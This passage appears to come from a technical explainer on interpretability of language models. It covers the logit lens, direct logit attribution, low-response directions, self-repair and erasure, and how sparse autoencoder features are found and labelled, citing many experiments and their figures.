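A stronger decoder found more information in the activations. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict the answers from the unsteered activations, and tested them on words they had not seen. Identical networks trained on shuffled answers served as controls. In five of the original ten cases, the network clearly beat its control. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the network had the right token in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. For colours, the networks scored over 80%, but the controls did better because there are so few colours to guess from. So in at least half of the ten cases, the activation contained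 information about the answer that was missing from the list.

Grammatical information is another kind of content that has no word of its own. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to track that the subject is plural, but a list of tokens can be expected to show this at most by ranking "are" above "is". *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took the final activation for this prompt from Pythia-1B, an open research model, after 1,000 steps of training. The activation favoured "is" when read with the unembedding matrix from that step, but "are" when read with the matrix from the end of training. Linear probes also detected the subject's number before the model's outputs showed it. The information was thus already in the activation, but the ranking depended on how far the model had learned to express it.

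### Directions that barely move the logits

Some directions affect the logits much more than others. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a *singular value*, the distance the logit vector moves when the activation moves one unit along that direction. Miyashita found that the largest singular value in Gemma-2-2B is 410 and the second largest is 107. The first direction most favours tokens in pre-nineteenth-century English spelling, so a large singular value is a poor guide to what matters in ordinary text.

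A large change along the directions at the other end moves most logits only slightly. Researchers often define these as the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which is 205 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes these directions as making up a substantial part of the residual stream's length but having little direct effect on the next token. In the ten models that Xu studied, the bottom 5% held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variation between activations in the last layers.

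Two papers from 2024 identified specific functions for these directions. According to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026), Cancedda called them the *dark space* and found that the vector at the first position of a text lies almost entirely within it. Attention heads with no useful information to retrieve can therefore attend to that position with little effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that regulate the model's confidence. According to Xu, these neurons write into the low-response directions and act through the scale of the final normalisation.

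For example, suppose the invented model has a fourth dimension in which every unembedding vector is zero. The final activation (7, 5, 1, 0) has a scale of 4.33, and "peso" has a probability of 71%. If a neuron adds 15 in the fourth dimension, the scale doubles to 8.66, all the logits halve, and "peso" drops to 50%. The model's prediction is much less confident, but the ranking of tokens is the same. Direct logit attribution treats the scale as fixed, so it gives the neuron a contribution of zero to every token.

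Kuleshova and colleagues looked for other uses of the dark space. They gave models sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Models normally reproduce the second half almost perfectly. The researchers then exchanged the dark parts of the activations between different sequences, in four consecutive layers at a time, and left the first position alone. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. Exchanging a set of directions from the middle of the range, chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text, left copying largely intact. The effect was similar but smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

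A second experiment used passages containing a false statement, so that a model could answer either from the passage or from memory. The researchers shuffled the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23, and measured how often the model still preferred the answer in the passage. They also asked questions of fact without any passage:

| Model and test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
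|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer from passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer from passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, these directions are important for using the passage but almost irrelevant for recalling facts. Strengthening the dark part also made both models follow the passage more often, up to a point. A logit lens reading at these layers might show both candidate answers but little of the information that helps decide between them.

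Xu points out that such directions can still noticeably affect the output in some contexts. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" equal chances after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the odds to 73:27. The same change to two very unlikely tokens makes no visible difference. A singular value weights all tokens equally, and nearly all of them are unlikely in any given context. A direction can therefore have a small singular value and still change the odds between the few likely tokens.

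To test this, Xu altered the final activation along the bottom 5% of directions and compared the results with random alterations of the same length. The alterations along these directions moved the logits less than the random ones did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. They changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random alterations. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss in prediction accuracy.

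Calling these directions dark is also somewhat exaggerated. Their average squared singular value was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, so the logits still respond to them. At the last layer, their effect may well be visible at the top of the list, for example as "cup" overtaking "glass", but the list doesn't explain why the order changed. Xu studied only the final activation, and whether the same holds at earlier layers is an open question.

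### When an incomplete reading is enough

A reading doesn't have to be complete to be useful when the question is about particular tokens. To find out why a model is about to answer in French instead of English, a researcher can compare two tokens and ignore everything else in the activation. The difference between "are" and "is" likewise gives a reasonable indication of how a trained model has represented the subject of a sentence, provided the researcher knows in advance to look for it.

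An incomplete reading can also be enough when the context fills in the rest. Gong and colleagues gave models a prompt and the first token of a concept, and the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. A person who sees "black" in a prompt about gravity and trapped light will probably also think of a black hole. But those prompts were written to identify the concept, so much of this accuracy may come from the prompt rather than the token. The context helps least when a researcher is looking for something that can't be guessed from the prompt.

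The reply fails when someone takes a token's absence from the list as evidence that the model isn't representing something. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on vocabulary projections could miss function vectors entirely, and the nonsense tokens these vectors project to support this warning. Even the first token of a concept is often missing. Gong and colleagues reworded 1,518 of their prompts in three ways and checked whether the concept's first token reached the top ten at any of the middle layers they examined. Depending on the wording, it did for 63% to 72% of prompts in Gemma-3-12B, 42% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 3% to 19% in Qwen3-14B. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the concept when given these prompts, but the token would also be absent if the model had formed the concept and the lens had missed it.

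## When does a token reading misreport what the model computes?

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component's output adds directly to a token's final score, not the effects of that output through later layers. A contribution can therefore be arithmetically correct and still mislead readers about why the model predicted the token. The logit lens has a related weakness, because it decodes a vector from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would not change it.

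### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe the problem using terms from the study of causation. The *direct effect* of changing a component's output is the change in a logit when every other component keeps its original output. The *total effect* is the change when later components run on the altered vectors. The *indirect effect* is the part of the total effect that passes through those later components. Direct logit attribution measures direct effects, while ablation measures total effects.

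They compared each layer's direct contribution to the output with the total effect of ablating that layer in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. The 1,209 prompts each asked for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than expected from the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lose information they might need. The two measures agreed well only in late layers. Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects but almost no direct effect. A component with a tiny direct contribution may thus be essential, and ablating it is the simplest way to find out.

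### Writing and erasing

A component can also have a large contribution and make no difference. Suppose the invented model for "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" has two more attention heads. One writes (0, 10, 0) into the residual stream early on. The other, in a later layer, responds to this vector by writing (0, −10, 0). The two outputs cancel, so the final vector is still (7, 5, 1), its scale is still 5, and "peso" still leads "krone" by 1.8. Attribution splits the lead like this:

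| Component | Contribution to the lead of "peso" over "krone" |
|---|---|
| Starting vector | −0.4 |
| Early head | +4.0 |
| Original head | +2.2 |
| Feed-forward block | 0 |
| Erasing head | −4.0 |
| **Sum** | **1.8** |

Ablating the early head leaves the prediction exactly the same, even though that head looks like the main reason for the answer. Without the early head's output, the erasing head has nothing to erase and writes zero. A logit lens reading taken between the two heads would also mislead, because it would include a vector that never reaches the output.

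Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components clear space for others in the crowded residual stream, a role they called memory management. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a research model with four layers and 512 dimensions. To measure how much of a head's output *b* remained in the stream *a*, they used the ratio

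$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head had written its output, and it stayed there until the attention block of the third layer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that these six heads copy information from, and changed nothing else. The ratio stayed at 0.91 instead of dropping to 0.12, so the six heads were responding to the first head's output.

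Direct logit attribution was misleading about the first head. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model favoured "bottom" over "top", and the head appeared to be partly responsible. Janiak and colleagues then gave the head 300 unrelated texts as input, while keeping the comparison between "bottom" and "top". The head still promoted "bottom" about as much as before, so it can't be computing where something is in a cupboard. The contributions of the other heads that attribution had ranked highest changed sharply in the same test.

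This test is useful for any head with a suspiciously large contribution. Averaging over prompts with different right answers also helps, because a constant push towards "bottom" favors the right answer on some prompts and a wrong answer on others.

The GELU-4L result concerns one head in one small model, but layers in some larger models also cancel part of what earlier layers wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

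When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Among the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer reversed some almost completely and strengthened others. They suggest that one layer writes several candidates and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. They didn't test this idea, but if it is right, a reading taken just after a layer will include candidates that the next layer removes.

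Cancellation also distorts any count of the components behind a prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of single neurons and attention channels in eighteen models. The negative contributions to the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net score, so a net score of 1 typically consisted of about +8 and −7. Ranking components by the absolute size of their contributions makes a single prediction seem to depend on thousands of them. But in a model the size of GPT-2 small that Oskin trained, eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight random components were never enough in 115 predictions. Rerunning the model with only the supposedly important components is therefore a useful check on a long list of contributions.

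### Self-repair

Ablation can mislead too, because the rest of the model may compensate for the part removed. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a later attention layer often contributed more to the same token, and some late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

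Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two measures:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair of single heads in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

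Some of this gap arises without any component compensating. Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller scale and enlarges all the remaining contributions. When we removed the feed-forward block from the invented model, the logit of "peso" fell by 1.47, although the block had contributed 2.4. The difference of 0.93 counts as self-repair, even though only normalisation follows the block. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

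Erasure produces the same gap. In the erasure example, ablating the early head removes a contribution of 4.0 but leaves the lead unchanged, which counts as self-repair of 4.0. But no other head has compensated for the loss, because the early head had no net effect on the lead.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of this kind. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each strength. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the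 signal is weak enough and then jump. Most of the components followed a straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose *own* is 0 and γ is −0.7. With the full signal, the component works against the verdict by 0.7, and with no signal it does nothing. An ablation that removes the signal would therefore record a gain of 0.7, although the component has only stopped opposing a signal that is gone. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, of which 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since they selected components that write words about truth and falsity and tested only one kind of question.

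Their account does not fully fit the best-known example of backup behaviour. To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. The paper's method measures how much damage ablating each head does before and after the three main heads are removed, and looks for heads whose importance grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. Of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test in the same circuit, seven behaved as counterweights and three didn't fit the rule.

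Later heads may respond to an intervention in two different ways. *Copy-suppression* heads lower the score of a token that earlier components are already promoting. In an experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), these heads contributed more to the answer when the researchers cut only the direct path to them from the heads that retrieve the answer. Backup heads hardly changed after this cut but contributed more after a full ablation, so they seem to respond to a wider change in the computation.

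When attribution and ablation disagree, a researcher can recompute every later component's contribution in the ablated run to see which ones changed. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed, and replacing a head's output with its output on other text rather than with zeros, because zeros change the scale more.

### When a late layer suppresses the right answer

Negative contributions are not always harmless. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) argues that models sometimes compute the right answer and then suppress it. The researchers asked twelve models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models had to answer immediately, and 1, 2 and 3 were correct equally often. Most models did little better than chance, and the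 Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time.

Yet linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, in Qwen2.5-3B, the model tested at that position. So some of the information is lost between the word and the end of the prompt, before any late suppression.

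The researchers used the logit lens to find where the answer goes wrong, tracking the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 in the last attention block and 8 in the last feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

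However, the gap can grow without the model suppressing the right answer. If the lens gives both answers 2% in one layer, then gives the wrong answer 60% and the right one 20% in a later layer, the gap grows by 40 points even though the right answer becomes ten times as likely. The averages also include only prompts that the models got wrong, so the wrong answer must be more likely than the right one by the final layer.

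Their patching experiment is better evidence. The researchers took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied one component's activation from the first prompt's run into the second's. This normally moves the output towards the first prompt's answer or does nothing. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B moved it 10% to 15% away from that answer. So this head seems to push the output away from the right count, even though the experiment used only prompts where the model already favoured the right count.

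Cutting the path between an earlier and a later component shows whether the later one is reacting to the earlier one, but it can't separate suppression from clean-up, since both involve a reaction. Two other interventions should give different results in the two cases:

| Intervention | Clean-up | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Give the earlier component unrelated text | It promotes the same tokens as before | It stops promoting the right answer |
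| Ablate the later component on prompts with different answers | The same tokens rise every time | The right answer rises, whichever it is |

The most direct test for letter counting would be to ablate the last feed-forward block and see whether the model counts better. Self-repair is hardly a concern, because only the normalisation comes after that block, and a researcher can hold its scale fixed.

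### A readable word that the model doesn't use

A lens can also show a correct intermediate step that plays no part in the answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the Jacobian lens's top word was "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin". It looks as if the model identifies the state there and then looks up its capital.

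Editing the activations led to a different conclusion. "Texas" was also readable at the word "Dallas", many layers earlier. In questions of this type, replacing the state or country with another at the city's position could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases. The model didn't use the state or country at the last position. Apparently, it does the second step elsewhere, and the "Texas" readable at the last position is left over.

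The effect of an edit depends on the layer as well as the position. In a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the activation at "Russia" with one from the same prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards, because later positions had already picked up the information. An edit that fails at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model never used the word, so the experiment has to cover several layers and positions.

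### Coordinates that change between layers

The logit lens also misreads a vector when a middle layer stores a concept along a different direction from the one the last layer uses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix.

Suppose a middle layer of the invented model already holds everything needed for "peso", but with the sign of the second coordinate reversed, so that the vector is (7, −5, 1) instead of (7, 5, 1). A later layer will restore the sign. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "krone" a logit of 4.0, "dollar" 2.6 and "peso" only 1.8, which makes "krone" 74% likely. This reading is wrong, and the list of tokens contains no sign of the error.

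Belrose and colleagues measured such drift by comparing how the coordinates of the activations vary together in each pair of layers. In Pythia-12B, these patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and often changed sharply at the last layer. The comparison has to leave out a few coordinates whose extreme values can hide the drift. Another check is to train a tuned lens on one layer and apply it to others. The lens lost little accuracy on neighbouring layers and more where the patterns differed more.

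Using the wrong coordinates can also hide a real connection. Oskin tried to predict which earlier components drive a later one. Describing the earlier component through the unembedding matrix and the later one in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Describing both in the later layer's coordinates gave +0.28 for the same connections. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that research on self-repair has missed some components for a similar reason. Earlier studies looked for compensating components with direct logit attribution, which becomes less reliable further from the output, and found them only in late layers.

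Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens often just returns the latest input token. This failure is easy to detect by comparing the lens's top token with the input token at each position. A tuned lens usually works better on such models, although it can skip an intermediate step and show the final answer instead.

The lens may also favour certain tokens whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text, once for the model's output (*p*) and once for the lens at a given layer (*q*), and computed

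$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This measure compares the overall share of probability that the lens and the model give each token, so it can be zero even if the lens is wrong about individual positions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives the tokens that the model predicts about a sixteenth of their proper probability, and the missing probability goes to other tokens. The outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. It is therefore worth running the lens on a few hundred unrelated texts before interpreting a striking token, to see how often the same token comes up.

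## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and how do they get their names?

Token readings describe every activation with a fixed set of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its directions from the activations themselves and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

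### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *s* with one number per feature, which is the strength at which that feature fires. The decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation *ĥ*:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,s + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has a row in W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vector *b*_pre is the same for every activation, and *b*_enc holds one constant per feature, which makes that feature more or less likely to fire.

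Training adjusts all of these numbers to make *ĥ* close to *h*. With this goal alone, an autoencoder could rebuild activations perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless, because there are many more features than dimensions. Training therefore also allows only a few features to fire at once. If the superposition hypothesis is right and activations are sums of a few concept directions, then the directions that rebuild them with the fewest terms should be those of the concepts.

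One way to enforce sparsity is to add a penalty on the total strength, called an L1 penalty, to the squared error:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

Increasing λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The other way to limit the number of active features is top-k, which Gao and colleagues used. It keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is just the squared error.

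A low value of this loss doesn't guarantee good features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own direction, rebuild each one perfectly with a single feature, and reveal nothing about the model.

### An example in two dimensions

In this example, the activation is *h* = (3, 1) and the autoencoder has three features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and *b*_pre is zero. The L1 version has λ = 2. Subtracting 1 from each dot product before applying ReLU minimizes the loss for this activation, so *b*_enc is −1 for every feature. The top-k version has *k* = 1 and no constants.

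| | Direction | Dot product with *h* | Strength, L1 | Strength, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reconstruction** | | | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| **Error** | | | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Only feature 1 fires in both versions. The L1 version could have rebuilt *h* exactly with strengths of 3 and 1, but the penalty would have been 8, which is more than its actual loss of 6 (2 for the squared error plus 4 for the penalty). The penalty also reduces the strength of feature 1 from 3 to 2, an effect called shrinkage, which doubles the squared error compared with top-1.

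Features 1 and 2 cover both dimensions, but they can't rebuild an activation such as (−3, −4) because strengths can't be negative. Feature 3 rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 5.

A sparse autoencoder trains only on unlabelled activations and produces a numbered list of directions without names. Feature 2 might stand for currencies, the second half of an analogy, or something people have no word for. After training, someone has to work out what each feature stands for, usually in one of two ways.

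### Labels from activating texts

The more common way to name a feature is to collect texts in which it fires and describe what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated this for autoencoders with up to hundreds of thousands of features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran the language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and listed how strongly it fired on each. They then prompted Llama-3.1-70B to write a short description of the pattern. They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200.

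One feature fired in passages containing "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages in which one feature fired most strongly, the label was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When they used passages from the feature's full range of activation strengths, the label was better because it also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest passages gave the right label, and the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and possession.

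### Scoring a label

Researchers can compare such labels by testing how well they predict where the feature fires. In *detection* scoring, a second model receives the label and a few texts, then outputs 1 for each text in which it predicts the feature fires anywhere and 0 for each of the others. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate the feature, spread evenly over its range of activation strengths, and 100 that don't.

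Suppose the judge answers 1 for 80 of the 100 activating texts and for 30 of the 100 others. It is right about 80 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 150 of the 200 texts, so the label scores 0.75, which is typical. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.74 or 0.76, depending on the texts, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51. The narrow label about buffers scored 0.74 and the wide one 0.93.

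A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because half the test texts activate the feature, while hardly any ordinary texts do. If one text in a thousand activates the feature, then 100 out of 100,000 do. The judge in the example would pick out 80 of these, but also 29,970 texts that don't activate it. Only about one in 376 of the texts it picked would activate the feature.

Random texts are also an easy test of a label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" was far too broad, but it scored well under an older method. It can also score well under detection, because few randomly chosen texts contain the word "stop".

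The older method, *simulation*, has a model predict the feature's strength at each token. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that this is expensive and needs a large model to give meaningful results. A cheaper method, *fuzzing*, has a model judge whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens. Even the cheaper methods can cost more than labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of $5 for labelling 540 features and $45 for scoring the labels by detection and fuzzing.

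### Labels from the vocabulary

The other way to name a feature is to project its decoder direction *d* onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, and read off the tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses. This method needs no texts. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 small. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write the label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens.

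Some features are easy to name from their token lists. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" among the top ten tokens. The list for another feature in the same layer includes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which are just as consistent but much less informative.

The method can also help with features that seem never to fire and so have no activating texts to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took such features from Gemma-2-2B and built prompts from their token lists and the labels based on those lists. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in feed-forward blocks. Most often, a single token from the list was enough to activate the feature.

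### What each kind of label leaves out

Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary applies the logit lens to a different vector, so it has the same limits. An autoencoder might learn one direction for "black hole", but the list of tokens would show "black" at best, so a name based on that list would lose the concept the autoencoder had separated out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can describe only what vocabulary tokens can express, and expect it to struggle with features that track a token's position in the text.

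Short lists of top tokens can mislead here too. One GPT-2 feature seemed, from its top ten tokens, to promote two-letter tokens in capitals. When Bloom and Lin looked at the scores for the whole vocabulary, they found that it promoted capitalised tokens of many lengths.

The projection also ignores everything that later layers do with the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the effect of a small increase in a feature's strength on the logits, leaving normalisation aside, as

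$$W_U\Big[\prod_k (I + J_k)\Big]d$$

where *k* runs over the later attention and feed-forward blocks, and *J*ₖ describes how block *k*'s output responds to a small change in its input. Projection sets every *J*ₖ to zero and keeps only the direct effect. A feature whose job is to direct a later attention head to the right word may therefore have a list of tokens that means nothing.

Liu and Deng counted the features whose top tokens form a coherent list, meaning that the tokens are spelled alike, have similar vectors, and stand out from the rest. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, and the spelling rule excludes some lists that a person could easily name. The pattern across layers is more reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the early layers and over half did in the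 last, where the logit lens also works best.

When a feature's list of top tokens is coherent, it describes a real effect. Liu and Deng removed features with coherent lists one at a time and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than when they removed a feature of matching size without a coherent list.

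Labels based on activating texts can be any phrase, such as "things with four legs", so they aren't limited to single tokens in the model's vocabulary. But they describe only what makes a feature fire, and two features that fire on the same texts could have opposite effects on the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is hard to identify from either the texts that activate it or the words it promotes alone. It activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

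Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two methods' labels on a sample of 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed tests of both kinds. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For the rest, the labels described complementary aspects of the feature, or the vocabulary label was more general. Combining both sources gave better labels than either alone, though many features still have no reliable name.

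### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even perfect labels would cover only the reconstruction *ĥ*, and the remaining difference, *h* − *ĥ*, can greatly affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing them is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

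Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this error can be partly predicted from the activation, so it isn't purely random noise. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and a linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder.

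The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If most activations resemble (3, 1), the top-1 autoencoder keeps dropping the second coordinate, and a map that copies this coordinate predicts the error perfectly. The result therefore suggests that autoencoders consistently miss certain parts of the activation space.

Would a larger autoencoder solve this? For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that an autoencoder with *W* features leaves unexplained:

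$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

About 12% of the variance was captured by neither the autoencoder nor the linear map, and this share stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew. If it consisted of rare features that small autoencoders had missed, it should have shrunk. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the two parts of the error separately. The autoencoder trained on the part the linear map couldn't predict left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to label. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

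These differences are small, and the lower limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation from autoencoders with up to a million features. At some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank somewhat as the autoencoders grew. But a better way of choosing the strengths, with the same directions, hardly reduced it. Some of what activations contain may not be a sum of a few directions.

### Vectors unlike the training data

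An autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, and it can badly misread other vectors from the same space. This matters because researchers would like to use features to explain steering vectors. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried it with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They built it from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma-2-2B, one with a corrigible answer and one without, by averaging the differences between the two activations. They then ran an autoencoder on this vector and on a vector of zeros:

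| Rank | Steering vector: feature (strength) | Zero vector: feature (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (95.0) | 4888 (89.1) |
| 2 | 15603 (36.3) | 15603 (35.9) |
| 3 | 12695 (22.6) | 7589 (19.8) |
| 4 | 7589 (18.9) | 15471 (11.8) |
| 5 | 2350 (11.4) | 2350 (10.7) |

Four of the top five features are the same, so they can't have much to do with corrigibility. They activate because of the encoder's constants. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the direction of feature 4888 whatever the text, and the autoencoder has learned a constant of 86.2 to offset it. Subtracting one activation from another removes that component but leaves the constant in place, so the feature activates. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because that doesn't restore the missing component.

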